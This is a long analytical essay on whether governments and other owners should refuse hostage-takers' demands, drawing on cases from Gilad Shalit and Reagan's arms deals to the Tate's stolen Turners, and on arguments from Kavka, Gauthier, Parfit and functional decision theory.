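Militants led by Hamas captured the Israeli soldier Gilad Shalit, aged 19, near the Gaza border in June 2006. His parents campaigned for his release for more than five years. In the summer of 2010 they walked from their home in the north to Jerusalem. Thousands of people joined them on the way, and they kept a protest tent near the prime minister's residence. In October 2011 Benjamin Netanyahu's cabinet voted 26 to 3 to exchange 1,027 prisoners for him. A newspaper poll that week found 79% of Israelis in favour of the exchange and 14% against.

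Netanyahu had argued in his books that governments should never release terrorists in such exchanges. Polls after the deal showed his popularity rising. One of the freed prisoners, Yahya Sinwar, led Hamas in Gaza when it attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

Gilbert and Prather recount that Hamas and its partners killed more than 1,200 people in that attack and took 251 hostages from over twenty countries. Within days the hostages' families formed an organisation. They held weekly rallies in a Tel Aviv plaza that became known as Hostages Square, where a clock showed how long the hostages had been gone. The parents of Hersh Goldberg-Polin, who was 23, spoke at the Democratic convention in Chicago in August 2024 and pressed Netanyahu to make concessions. Less than two weeks later, Israeli soldiers found the bodies of their son and five other hostages, whom the captors had shot. Hundreds of thousands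 of Israelis protested, and the largest trade union federation called a general strike.

*Forming and changing opinions about hostage negotiations during war* surveyed the same group of Israelis repeatedly during the war. A few weeks after the Hamas attack, 87.4% said that returning the hostages was of the utmost importance and 88.6% said the same of defeating Hamas, so few were choosing between the two. When asked about an actual deal in October 2024, 56.8% supported it. In October 2025, 72.0% supported the deal then proposed, but the terms had changed, so the rise does not only reflect changed opinions. The drop from 87.4% to 56.8% also runs against the idea that concrete cases always favour conceding, because people know the concessions in an actual deal as well as the beneficiaries.

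Israel exchanged prisoners for hostages in November 2023, in early 2025 and again in October 2025, when Hamas released the last living captives. After the first exchange, more than a year passed without another, despite the rallies, the strike and, for at least part of that time, majority support for a deal. Netanyahu's far-right coalition partners threatened to bring down his government if he ended the war on Hamas's terms. Losing a few ministers would do more political damage to a leader in that position than the families' anger.

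The families disagreed about what to ask for. Ronen and Orna Neutra, whose son Omer was a captured tank commander, asked the Republican convention that summer, "Where is the outrage?" Petersen (2026) argues in *How anger and contempt affect hostage recovery policy* that such emotions affect how a government weighs recovering hostages against punishing their kidnappers. Small and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones. If a threatener becomes well known, the public may therefore demand an attack on it instead of a concession.

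Faure (2015), in *Negotiating Hostages with Terrorists*, claims that no democratic public would accept a government that does nothing while kidnappers behead its citizens. Yet he describes Britain keeping to its refusal to give in while al-Qaeda's North African branch killed Edwin Dyer and Islamic State beheaded Alan Henning. British newspapers had kept quiet about Henning's capture at the government's request until his captors showed him in a video, so for most of his captivity nobody was publicly counting the days.

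### Whether voters punish a broken pledge

If voters punished leaders who broke their word, a leader who had publicly refused to give in would be penalised for yielding. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost, following work by James Fearon in 1994. Michael Tomz tested it in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), a survey experiment with just over 1,100 American adults. Respondents read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version the American president stays out. In another he threatens to push the invader back by force and then does nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the president who had made the threat, and higher still if he had escalated before backing down.

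Critics doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, argued that leaders in real crises avoid unambiguous threats, and that voters care more about the policy than about whether the leader keeps their word. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, showed that some of the disapproval in experiments like Tomz's comes from people who dislike the threat of force itself, so the experiments probably overstate how much people mind inconsistency.

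A commitment to refuse is a promise not to do something, whereas Tomz's president promised to act. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), by Jack Levy and colleagues, is a closer match because it also tested a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in. That president lost support too, but less than one who backed down from a threat. An owner counting on its voters to hold it to a refusal should probably expect the smaller penalty.

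Polls taken outside a crisis make the penalty for paying look larger. Siegel (2014), in *Poll*, reported that 72% of American voters surveyed shortly after Foley's murder opposed paying ransoms to terrorists and 11% were in favour. In six Western countries, YouGov found more people against ransoms than for them, whether the hostage-taker was a bank robber, a criminal gang, an Islamist group or a foreign government. RUSI, the London defence institute that was YouGov's partner on that poll, published the results as *The Policy Works Until it Gets Personal*, a title suggesting that this opposition may weaken when a case becomes personal.

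*Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings* (Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier, 2024) examines how firm that opposition is. In the first of its three studies, 301 Americans rated the statement that the government should never concede to terrorist demands at an average of 4.96 on a scale from 1 to 7. Across the studies, most people considered only one side of the problem or understood it incompletely, and support for concessions rose when the researchers told them what concessions achieve. In a hostage crisis, families and the press supply this information, but they have much less to say about the kidnappings that a refusal might prevent.

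Public reaction to a concession also depends on which leader makes it. Gilbert and Prather surveyed 1,895 Americans in 2020 and 2,677 in January 2025 about an invented captive and several ways of getting him or her back. The 2025 survey attributed the plan either to President Biden or to President-elect Trump. Democrats were less supportive of every option when it came from Trump, and Republicans were less supportive of every option except prisoner exchanges when it came from Biden. Republicans also disliked ransoms more than Democrats did. A Republican president who concedes therefore gets some forgiveness from his own party, and Democrats mostly like negotiated deals anyway. A threatener that knew this might expect more concessions from a leader whose party talks tough.

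Parents were more willing than other people to support ransoms in a 2025 survey and rescue missions in a 2020 survey. Gilbert and Prather attribute this to public appeals by captives' parents. That is plausible, but the finding is a correlation, and parents favoured different options in the two surveys.

Neither Gilbert and Prather nor Mertes and colleagues compared a leader who breaks a pledge to refuse with one who never made it, so the best evidence on the effect of breaking a pledge comes from a few presidents. Ronald Reagan had promised never to make concessions to terrorists. When his arms deals with Iran became public in November 1986, his approval in the New York Times/CBS poll fell from 67% to 46% within a month. The secrecy, the sale of weapons to an enemy and the use of the profits to fund rebels in Nicaragua all contributed, so the broken pledge explains only part of the fall.

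Jimmy Carter suffered politically because the hostages in Tehran stayed there. He ordered a rescue that his advisers had called "self-defeating and probably suicidal", and eight American servicemen died in it. In a New York Times poll after he lost the 1980 election, 20% of voters named the hostage crisis as his worst failure, and 23% of those who had switched their vote in the last days said it decided them. The economy hurt him too. In 2011, voters rewarded Netanyahu for reversing himself, presumably because a young soldier came home. These cases suggest that voters care more about how a crisis ends than whether the leader kept his word. Audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer for breaking a public commitment, are therefore a weak support for a refusal, since conceding usually brings the hostages back.

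Voters also cannot punish concessions they don't find out about. Gilbert and Prather point out that the American ban on concessions technically covers only ransoms that the government itself pays to designated terrorist organisations, and that the government often makes or condones other concessions. Insight Threat Intelligence reviewed 20 countries and found large differences between what governments say about ransoms and what they do. Faure describes European governments sending money through intermediaries and sometimes hiding it in development aid.

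### The Tate's stolen Turners

In July 1994 thieves took two late paintings by J.M.W. Turner from an exhibition in Frankfurt. They belonged to the Tate, Britain's national gallery of British art, whose insurers paid it £24 million. In 1998 the Tate bought back the right to the paintings from the insurers for £8 million, so that it would own them if they turned up. It then paid 10 million Deutschmarks, a little over £3 million, through a Frankfurt lawyer who was in touch with the people holding them. One painting came back in 2000 and the other in 2002. Sandy Nairne, who led the recovery for the Tate, describes it in *Art Theft and the Case of the Stolen Turners* (2011).

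The Tate sought court approval for the payment, which it described as a fee for information leading to the paintings' recovery. To anyone considering stealing a Turner, that differs little from a ransom. The holders don't seem to have threatened to destroy the paintings, but they could sell them to almost nobody else, and damp or rough handling would eventually have ruined them.

The Tate faced much less public pressure than a government with human hostages does. No parents gave interviews, and a painting in a cellar doesn't suffer. The Tate could therefore take eight years to recover its paintings. It even kept the first painting's return secret for more than two years to avoid endangering the second, which would be nearly impossible with a released person. An insurer had also valued the loss in advance, so the trustees could compare the cost of paying with a definite sum.

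The same thieves had taken a painting by Caspar David Friedrich that belonged to a museum in Hamburg. Press accounts say that the museum declined to pay the lawyer for its return and got it back in 2003 anyway. By then the thieves had the Tate's money and a picture they could not sell, so the Hamburg case is weak evidence of what would have happened if the Tate had refused to pay.

An owner should find it easier to refuse when the hostage is an object rather than a person, because there is less public pressure to give in. If the group with explosives in the museum's storerooms has no human hostages, most voters will forgive the regional government for losing the collection, but few will forgive it for handing over a tenth of its computing power. Famous objects are an exception. After a thief took the *Mona Lisa* in 1911, crowds queued at the Louvre to see the empty space on the wall, and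 a threat to an object like that could lead to street protests.

A unique manuscript, however, cannot be replaced, and much of its value is to people not yet born. These people are statistical victims in Schelling's sense, and only curators and trustees speak for them. An owner that cares about heritage for their sake will be drawn towards paying, even though few of its citizens feel the same, and it can pay quietly because few people are watching. The Tate's case suggests that the pressure to abandon a refusal in heritage cases comes from staff who love the collection.

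### Owners who face no voters

A company or rich individual with advanced AI does not answer to voters, so it faces neither the pressure that kept Carter's attention on Tehran nor any penalty voters impose for yielding. Gilbert and Prather note that when governments stay out of a kidnapping, families and employers often negotiate themselves, with help from security consultants and special insurance. They can usually do so in secret. A private owner that wants threateners to believe its refusal would have to create its own penalty for yielding and let them see it.

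Even without pressure from voters, such an owner's own feelings for a known victim can lead it to give in. J. Paul Getty, one of the richest men of his time, refused to pay when kidnappers took his 16-year-old grandson in Rome in 1973. He said that paying would put his 14 other grandchildren in danger, which is the standard argument for refusing. The kidnappers then cut off the boy's ear and posted it to a newspaper, which received it in November. Getty then helped to pay a ransom of about $3 million, lending part of it to his son at interest.

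The Tower Commission, which investigated the arms sales, attributed Reagan's support for them to his intense compassion for the hostages, so voters may not have been the main influence on him either. He kept supporting the sales against the advice of his secretaries of state and defence. If one person controls an AI company, his sympathies matter even more, because fewer people can stop him.

Employees would probably be the next strongest influence. If the hostages work for the company, their colleagues run the systems that the group wants to use and can threaten to resign, talk to reporters or hand over access themselves. Customers and investors can leave too, though they might leave as readily over a large transfer of computing power as over a death. A founder with a controlling stake can ignore investors more easily than a manager the board can dismiss.

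Families and the press would influence the company mostly through these people, unless the threat is against the public. A company that let a city's water be poisoned to protect its data centres would quickly hear from the city's government, which faces voters. The government could order the company to hand over the computing power, or take control of the data centres and hand it over itself. It might also forbid a transfer the company wanted to make. For threats on that scale, a private owner can credibly refuse only if its government would refuse too.

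## Whether an owner who cares should let the threat be carried out

An owner's conscience can partly replace a forfeit, because a government that thinks conceding is wrong suffers a loss by its own standards when it concedes. In the invented example, a loss of more than 26.4 would deter the group without any outside penalty, provided the group knew about the government's conviction. The conviction also has to last. Officials who accepted the argument for refusing in a quiet year will hear the best arguments against it in the week after a capture, when they badly want to believe them. How firm they stay depends partly on how good the argument for refusing is.

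Suppose the group at the waterworks releases ten of the eleven people on the night shift and keeps one, a chemist named Ana Ruiz. It will kill her unless the government hands over a tenth of its computing power. If the government concedes, she will almost certainly come home, but later groups will seize an unknown number of people they would otherwise have left alone.

### Ana Ruiz and the hostages who come later

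The usual argument for refusing is that future hostages matter as much as the current one. In 2011 Somali pirates were holding a Danish couple, Jan and Birgit Johansen, and their three children. Ole Martin Moen, then a doctoral student in philosophy, named all five and still argued against paying. He wrote that refusing would do great harm but paying would do more, because ransoms encourage piracy. Peter Singer made a similar argument about Islamic State's hostages in *The Ransom Dilemma*, published by Project Syndicate, and called refusal the only ethical policy.

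Concessions can also lead hostage-takers to demand more next time. In 1985 Israel freed 1,150 prisoners, about 80 of them convicted murderers, in exchange for three soldiers, and *Weighing Lives* (2018) describes that deal as setting the exchange rate for later ones. Carnegie Council's *Freeing Gilad* adds that long prison sentences deter attackers less if they expect to be freed early in an exchange.

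Paying a ransom can also fund further attacks. The World Economic Forum's *Should governments ever pay ransoms?* (2014) estimates that militant groups received $125 million in ransoms over six years, and argues that the money armed more militants for lethal attacks. The US Treasury's David Cohen, in *Kidnapping for Ransom*, gave a figure of about $120 million over eight years. Most of the people these groups kill live near them, and nobody represents those people when a foreign government negotiates.

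Fairness seems to favour refusing too. Ana does not deserve captivity, but neither will the people whom later groups take, and it is hard to see why being captured first should make her claim stronger. She could give up the claim herself. In the thirteenth century Rabbi Meir of Rothenburg, a prisoner of the emperor Rudolph, forbade his community to ransom him. According to First Things' *The Economics of Redeeming Captives*, he feared that a ransom would encourage others to seize hostages. He died in captivity. A government could ask staff in jobs with a risk of capture to give up the same claim beforehand, but a chemist who agreed in her first week may want to withdraw her consent once she is held at gunpoint.

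The case for conceding begins with what the government owes Ana in particular. The Conversation's *Paying ransom for hostages is sometimes the right thing to do* compares the state to a parent, who would surely have to pay a modest ransom to save a kidnapped child, even if paying encouraged other kidnappers. It argues that the state's power and authority over its citizens give it a similar duty to rescue them, unless something outweighs that duty. The duty may be outweighed, for example, if the captor probably won't release the hostage, the price is in the tens or hundreds of millions of pounds, or the hostage ignored official advice not to travel. Ana was at work in a public waterworks, so her claim is about as strong as a citizen's can be, though the price may still be too high.

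openDemocracy's *In the name of deterrence* points out that governments already pay to save lives, and might spend £50,000 to prevent one expected death on a dangerous road. It would seem sensible at least to consider an exchange for a hostage. The comparison leaves out the incentive, though, since repairing one road does not reward anybody for damaging another.

A stronger argument for conceding is that a government that pays for Ana will presumably pay for later hostages too, and most of them will come home. The Spectator describes the choice as one between a death now and the lesser harm of captivity for a larger number of people, and finds the right answer unclear. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of hostages die when their government refuses and 10% when it pays. Refusing then saves hostages' lives overall only if it prevents more than seven in eight kidnappings. A government that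 also counts the suffering of captivity, and the people killed with the ransom money, can justify refusing at a lower rate of prevention, but refusal must still prevent a good share of kidnappings.

Whether it does is uncertain. The Spectator notes that kidnappers often seize Westerners first and learn their nationality afterwards. The kidnappers who killed Edwin Dyer took Swiss and German captives along with him and eventually released them, reportedly for ransom. A refusal can hardly protect a country's citizens from kidnappers who don't know whom they are taking. This doubt is weaker in the waterworks case, because the group knows whose chemist it has. Giles Howdle found the same uncertainty in Poland's case, after Belarus's ruler, Alexander Lukashenko, engineered a humanitarian crisis to put pressure on the country. Poland could be justified in refusing if giving in would lead to more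 such crises and more suffering in total, but Howdle thought it far from obvious that giving in would do so.

Claire Finkelstein (2016), in *Reason and Morals in Hostage Negotiations*, asks which policy people would choose for a new society before knowing whether they would become hostages. A planner adding up everyone's welfare would probably ban negotiation, but an individual might not, because she would also consider how terrible it would be to die because nobody paid her ransom. Finkelstein adds that harsher punishment could deter kidnappers instead, so that nobody has to give up the chance of being ransomed. But her example assumes weak law enforcement and few prosecutions, and a longer sentence would do little to deter a kidnapper who doesn't expect the police to catch him. Someone choosing a policy in Finkelstein's example who cared only about surviving would ask the same question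 as above, whether refusal prevents enough kidnappings to make up for the hostages who die because of it.

### Howard's argument from complicity

Jeffrey Howard's *Kidnapped* (2017), the fullest philosophical treatment of the question, deals with ransoms that governments pay to terrorist organisations. Howard thinks the state's duty to protect its citizens from murder obliges it to pay unless something defeats that obligation. He argues that the danger to future victims is not weighty enough to defeat it, but that complicity is, because a ransom funds serious injustices and makes the state complicit in them. He concludes that paying is wrong unless the state can offset its contribution to those injustices.

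One can ask why the argument from complicity should succeed if the argument from danger to future victims fails. Paying a ransom encourages later kidnappings and funds later attacks, and both harms come about through somebody else's decision. Singer would presumably count the deaths in the same way. A possible answer is that encouragement gives the group only a motive, while money gives it the means. *Moral Coercion* (Bazargan 2014) uses "enabling" for supplying another person with the means to do harm, and distinguishes this from merely allowing harm.

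Even so, a ransom may enable rather little. Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* (2022) estimates that European ransoms brought ISIS tens of millions of dollars, 3–5% of its income in that period. It suggests that executing hostages may have helped the group more, by bringing it notoriety and recruits. If that is right, a government that refused to pay also helped ISIS, though unintentionally.

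Michael Blake, in *Paying for hostages' release involves moral risks*, holds a view similar to the offsetting condition, that a state which pays must mitigate the resulting harm. He was writing about a deal in which the United States unfroze $6 billion of Iranian funds to bring five Americans home. The offsetting condition is harder to meet for some concessions than for others. A government that has paid a few million dollars to a militia could spend at least as much protecting the villages the militia attacks. If it had instead handed over a tenth of its computing power, offsetting the harm would be much harder, because the government would have to find out what the group was doing with it.

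Bazargan writes about threats that force a choice between wronging one innocent person and wronging another. He sets aside ordinary ransom cases, since paying money need not wrong anyone else. Ana's case qualifies if the group will use the computing power to hurt people. On his account, such a threat makes a person's moral commitments defeat their own purpose, as the government's concern for Ana has put her in danger. Bazargan thinks this gives the target a limited right to refuse, even when conceding would do somewhat less harm. That right can justify refusing when the two harms are close, so it might apply when refusing endangers only Ana, but it would not justify letting a whole city drink poisoned water.

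He also observes that such threats don't work on someone who thinks certain acts are forbidden whatever the consequences. A government that sincerely believed this about arming hostile groups could refuse very credibly, but it would refuse even when a city was held hostage.

In *Getting away with it?*, Nili (2023) defends special duties in a related dispute over letting dictators escape into exile. Nili argues that a society may normally accept such a deal to get rid of its autocrat, even though it weakens deterrence against autocrats elsewhere, and that foreign countries entangled in the autocrat's rule should put their particular duties to his victims ahead of their general reasons to punish crimes like his. By the same reasoning, the government that employed Ana owes her more than it owes strangers whom some other group may seize. This supports giving her extra weight, but it leaves open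 how many strangers would outweigh her.

### Keeping a policy that no longer helps

If enough later hostages depend on the government's answer, refusing is the better act, and officials who believe this have no reason to change their minds after the capture. The choice is difficult when few later hostages depend on it. Suppose refusing to ransom Ana would save half a life on average among later hostages, because hardly any groups would hear about it. Suppose also that the government's reputation for refusing has already saved five lives by keeping other groups away. Those five are safe whatever the government does now, while paying would save Ana.

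Gregory Kavka (1978) studied this problem for nuclear weapons in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. A nation may be able to prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Forming that intention is then right, because it will probably prevent the attack. Retaliating would still be wrong, because it would kill millions of people after the intention had failed to prevent the attack. So it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. But a rational and good person cannot form the intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. Kavka drew the odd conclusion that it might be right for her to try to corrupt herself so that she would retaliate.

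His later toxin puzzle (1983) isolates the part about intentions. An eccentric billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You receive the money before the afternoon and don't have to drink the toxin to keep it. But you know that by then you will have no reason to drink it, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

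On this view the government was right to intend to refuse, but would be wrong to refuse now, because it would give up Ana for half a life. A group that knows the officials are decent and clear-headed can work this out, and will doubt their pledge. Refusing is morally easier than nuclear retaliation, because the group, not the government, does the killing, but the two cases have the same structure.

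David Gauthier (1984), in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, thought that Kavka had gone wrong by judging the act separately from the policy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is rational to adopt the policy that can be expected to turn out best, counting the cases in which it fails.
2. A policy of refusing includes refusing when somebody tests it. Someone who would give in at that point has a different policy, and people who can see this will treat them accordingly.
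3. So if adopting the policy was rational, carrying it out is rational too, even though the act on its own makes things worse.

The government should therefore refuse, since its policy has saved five people and will lead to one death. Officials who accepted this reasoning would not need the prospect of a penalty to make them keep their word.

Gauthier later changed his mind about threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he held that it is rational to keep to a plan only while doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. A nation whose deterrent threat has failed is worse off for having made it and should not retaliate. On this view, whether a government should keep refusing depends on what its policy has already achieved. If the policy has deterred groups that would have killed five people, the government is still better off for having adopted it and should refuse. If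 Ana's captors are the first group that ever considered a threat, the policy has achieved nothing and the government should concede. A group that knew this would strike soon after the pledge. The government also has no reliable way to count the groups it has deterred.

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, accepted the first of Gauthier's steps and rejected the last. In his example, an armed robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may well kill the family anyway to get rid of witnesses. If he refuses, the robber will probably shoot a child to show that he is serious. The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time, then says he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. Threats are useless against someone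 in this state, so the robber has little choice but to run. Parfit argues that it was rational to take the drug, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

Parfit gives another example that is closer to the government's position. Two people share a desert island. One of them owns a bomb and always carries out her threats, which she uses to make the other work for her. Each can see what the other is disposed to do. The worker frees himself by becoming a person who ignores threats, so that threatening him is pointless. One day she forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gives her a coconut. He refuses, and they both die. Parfit thinks the worker was right to become a person who ignores threats but irrational to refuse the coconut, because refusing was a disaster for him and helped nobody.

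On Parfit's view, the government should concede to save Ana unless it has made itself unable to do so. An owner that agrees with him needs an equivalent of the drug, and the threatener has to see it take effect, as the robber does. The robber's victim needs the drug to work for only fifteen minutes, but a government's refusal has to last for years. An owner that agrees with Gauthier's earlier view needs only to understand an argument, but the threatener can't tell whether the owner has understood it, since an owner that hasn't can still quote Gauthier.

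### Decision theories that refuse threats

Some researchers in AI safety have tried to build Gauthier's conclusion into the theory of rational choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision as the output of a procedure that other people may also be running, for instance to predict that decision. A functional decision theorist picks the output with the best results everywhere the procedure is run, including inside the threatener's prediction. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, gives similar answers. The agent picks the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, and does not reconsider when it learns which situation it is in.

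Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a blackmailer who has a computer program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1 million each. Once she starts it, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She predicts people perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay. A victim who looks only at the effects of paying will pay, since $1,000 is much less than $1 million, so he gets blackmailed. A functional decision theorist reasons that if his decision procedure led him to pay, the blackmailer would foresee it and start the program. His procedure therefore leads him to refuse, and the blackmailer leaves him alone.

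This is the basis of the claim that such agents don't give in to threats and therefore receive few. The claim relies on threateners being able to tell what kind of agent they are dealing with. That is easy to assume, but much harder in practice for a gang guessing about a regional government. Such an agent may also concede at random, slightly less often than would make threats worthwhile, as in the scheme described earlier for the water example.

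In Ana's case, the functional decision theorist agrees with the early Gauthier and refuses, because the same decision procedure kept the other groups away and saved five people. Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) objected in *On Functional Decision Theory*, much as Parfit would have, that it may be useful to be known as someone who refuses blackmail, but it doesn't follow that refusing is rational once the blackmail has arrived.

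Another problem is choosing the point in time from which to judge a policy. The puzzles in this literature specify a starting point, from which one can calculate which policy does best, but a real government isn't given one. It refuses if it asks what it would have chosen before anyone knew who the hostage would be, and concedes if it starts from the morning after the capture. Updateless decision theory favours the earlier standpoint, but doesn't specify how much earlier.

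### The threatener's side of the same argument

The most serious objection is that the threatener can reason in the same way. If a government gains by ignoring threats so that groups stop making them, a group may also gain by ignoring refusals so that governments stop refusing. The table uses the payoffs from the water example, with a hostage worth 25.

| | The government always refuses | The government concedes if threatened |
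|---|---|---|
| **The group threatens regardless** | Group −3, government −25 | Group 8, government −10 |
| **The group threatens only if it expects a concession** | Both 0 | Group 8, government −10 |

The government does better by conceding if the group is sure to threaten regardless, but the group does better by making no threat if the government is sure to refuse. Both outcomes are stable, and nothing in the table favours either. Functional decision theorists usually expect the outcome without threats, but a group following the same theory could expect to threaten and have the government concede. The result may then depend largely on who commits first.

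Some facts outside the table may decide whether an owner should refuse. Many owners face the same groups and can refuse together. A group that makes threats whether or not owners will refuse gains on average only if fewer than about 73% of owners always refuse, because it gains 8 when an owner gives in and loses 3 when one refuses. But the government loses 25 when a threat fails, far more than the group does, so the group can be stubborn for longer. Always refusing is worthwhile for a single government if fewer than 40% of groups would threaten it anyway, but few governments could estimate that share with much confidence.

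Ana's capture is evidence about how common it is for groups to ignore refusals. If the government's policy of refusing was well known, a group that took her anyway has misjudged the government, wants to be refused, or has decided to ignore refusals. An official who reasons in the ordinary way will conclude that such stubborn groups are more common than she thought, and may decide that refusing is no longer worthwhile. An updateless official won't revise her policy, because that would reward groups for being stubborn. If she is right, other groups will notice and stay away, but if most groups have already decided to ignore refusals, she will lose Ana and the next hostage as well.

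## New leaders, and laws that bind them

The arguments for refusing may convince one leader and mean nothing to the next. Suppose the head of the regional government has staked so much on her promise that conceding would cost her an extra 35. In the invented example, she then concedes only when the hostage is worth more than 45, which happens 10% of the time. Her successor has promised nothing and would concede 80% of the time. If r is the chance that the group will be dealing with the successor when the decision comes, the yield probability is

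0.1(1 − r) + 0.8r = 0.1 + 0.7r

This passes the break-even point of 0.27 when r is about 0.25. Making a threat is therefore worthwhile once the chance of replacement exceeds about one in four, however firm the present leader is.

### Waiting for a softer leader

A group that can hold a waterworks for only a few days gains little from an election next spring, but a group with a hidden hostage can wait for it. If the head of government has a one-in-ten chance of leaving office each year, the chance that she will have left within three years is 27%, which is already enough to make the group's average gain positive before the cost of guarding the hostage. If an election offers even odds of a new leader, waiting for it raises the probability of yielding to 45%. The group's average gain then rises from −1.9 to about 2, minus whatever it spends on guarding the hostage. Term limits are worse for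 the owner because they make replacement certain and its date public. The group can then spend up to 5.8 on waiting and still gain on average.

States that imprison foreigners for leverage can most easily wait for a new leader, since they already run prisons. Russia freed Robert Gilman, a former US marine, in August 2026 after 1,666 days (McGreevy, 2026, *Advocate tells freed Marine vet's physical, psychological torment in Russian prison*). His captivity began under President Biden and ended under President Trump, which shows that Russia could wait for a new president, but not that it was doing so.

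A new leader also takes no blame for hostages captured under a predecessor and gets the credit when they come home. In July 2026 Trump announced that Iran had let an American woman leave, and pointed out that she had been detained since December 2024, when Biden was in office (Hallas, 2026, *Trump says Iran allowed 'wrongfully detained' American to leave*).

A change of leader can also lead a group to act sooner. If the outgoing leader is the softer of the two, the group has a reason to strike or settle before she leaves. Iran released the American hostages in Tehran minutes after Reagan took office in January 1981, but it had already agreed the terms with Carter's negotiators, perhaps partly because it expected worse ones from Reagan.

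Private owners change too. Shareholders can sell a company within months, often after weeks of press speculation, and the heirs of an ageing founder may have said for years what they would do differently. A threatener watching either would know roughly when to act.

### American hostage policy since 1973

On 1 March 1973 gunmen from Black September, a Palestinian group, seized diplomats at a reception in Khartoum and demanded the release of prisoners in several countries. Nixon (1973), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters the next day that the United States would not pay blackmail. Within hours the gunmen killed the American ambassador, Cleo Noel, his deputy, George Curtis Moore, and a Belgian diplomat. Nixon (1973), in *Statement on the Slaying of Two American Diplomats by Terrorists in Khartoum*, then called on all nations to take a firm stand against terrorism. The Miller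 Center's published log of that afternoon's Oval Office tapes lists "Proximate cause" and "President's statement" under the ambassador's murder, so Nixon and his press secretary apparently discussed whether Nixon's words had set off the killings.

Later presidents repeated the refusal but made exceptions. In January 1986 Reagan signed a directive that ruled out ransoms, prisoner releases and policy changes, and in the same month he approved secret arms sales to Iran. George W. Bush renewed the refusal in 2002. In May 2014 Barack Obama's government released five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured soldier.

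Obama reviewed the policy after Islamic State murdered James Foley and other American hostages, and some of their families complained that officials had threatened to prosecute them if they paid. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2015) repeated the refusal in broad terms, ruling out any concessions to "individuals or groups" holding Americans, including ransoms, prisoner releases and policy changes. In his speech that day, Obama made a narrower promise of no concessions "such as paying ransom" to terrorist groups. Under the directive's wording, the exchange for Bergdahl a year earlier looks like a clear breach.

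In 2015 the US government changed how it treated hostages' families. According to Cronkite News' *Months after Kayla Mueller's death, Obama announces new hostage policy* (2015), it made clear that "no concessions" did not mean "no communication" with them. It also set up a permanent unit to coordinate recoveries, the Hostage Recovery Fusion Cell, and appointed an official to deal with families. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Hostage Policy* (2015) records that the Justice Department confirmed it had never prosecuted a hostage's family or friends for paying a ransom. Stimson (2015), in *Can Families Pay Ransom to Terrorists or Not?*, objected that the directive did not address enforcement of the law against giving material support to terrorists. Families and kidnappers could both reasonably take all this as permission to pay, so the change may have raised the yield probability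 for private hostages while the official refusal stayed the same.

Much of the later bargaining was with governments, as in the Biden administration's $6 billion deal with Iran in September 2023. By then, Congress had written into law the post of presidential envoy for hostage affairs, which Obama created in 2015. The United States was therefore legally required to employ someone to bring hostages home, while its promise to make no concessions for them rested on a directive that any president could replace.

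Trump's second administration has worked to penalize captors. An order he signed in September 2025 lets the secretary of state label a country a state sponsor of wrongful detention, and Congress wrote this power into law that December, according to Newsmax's *Rubio Slams Iran Over Detentions, Urges Americans to Leave* (2026). Countries with the label can face sanctions, export controls, visa bans and limits on the use of American passports, according to CBS News' *Trump administration labels Iran a state sponsor of wrongful detention*. Iran became the first country with the label in February 2026. A lawyer for one of the Americans imprisoned there told Hansler (2026), in *Trump administration designates Iran as a state sponsor of wrongful detention*, that the label would probably not free his client but would help. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the designation,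 so nobody can tell what the label alone would have done.

Neither the order nor the law stops a president from trading prisoners or money for a detainee. JNS's *US names Iran a state sponsor of wrongful detention* quotes Adam Boehler, then the hostage envoy, boasting that Trump had brought 175 people home in just over a year, but it doesn't give the terms of their release. In October 2026 Trump gave the post to John Coale, his envoy to Belarus (Attal 2026, *Trump appoints John Coale as Special Presidential Envoy for Hostage Affairs*). A captor would learn little from the official wording, which has barely changed since 1986, and more from how often each president makes deals.

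### What a law adds

A law can penalise a leader for conceding even if he never made the promise. In the example, if the group sees even odds of a new leader, the law must impose a penalty of at least 17.7 on a successor who concedes, which would lower his probability of yielding from 80% to about 45%. The owner needs a larger penalty, 26.4, when no firmer leader comes first. The smaller one is enough here because the group might still face the present head of government.

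The successor will discount any penalty he thinks he might escape. If he sees an even chance that nobody will prosecute him, the law needs a nominal penalty of about 35 to have the same effect. Prosecutors usually work for the government whose leader broke the law, and few will want to charge someone who has just brought a hostage home. American presidents are especially hard to prosecute because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they have broad immunity for official acts. They can also pardon their subordinates. In the exchange for Bergdahl, the administration ignored a law requiring 30 days' notice to Congress before it moved prisoners out of Guantánamo. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that this was illegal, but nobody faced charges.

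A law does more to bind the people whose help a leader needs than to bind the leader himself. The engineer who would grant access to the computing power, the lawyer who would carry the messages and the banker who would move the money can go to prison for carrying out a decision they had no say in. They may also care less about the hostage than the leader does. If enough of them refuse, the leader cannot concede, even if he is willing to accept the punishment himself.

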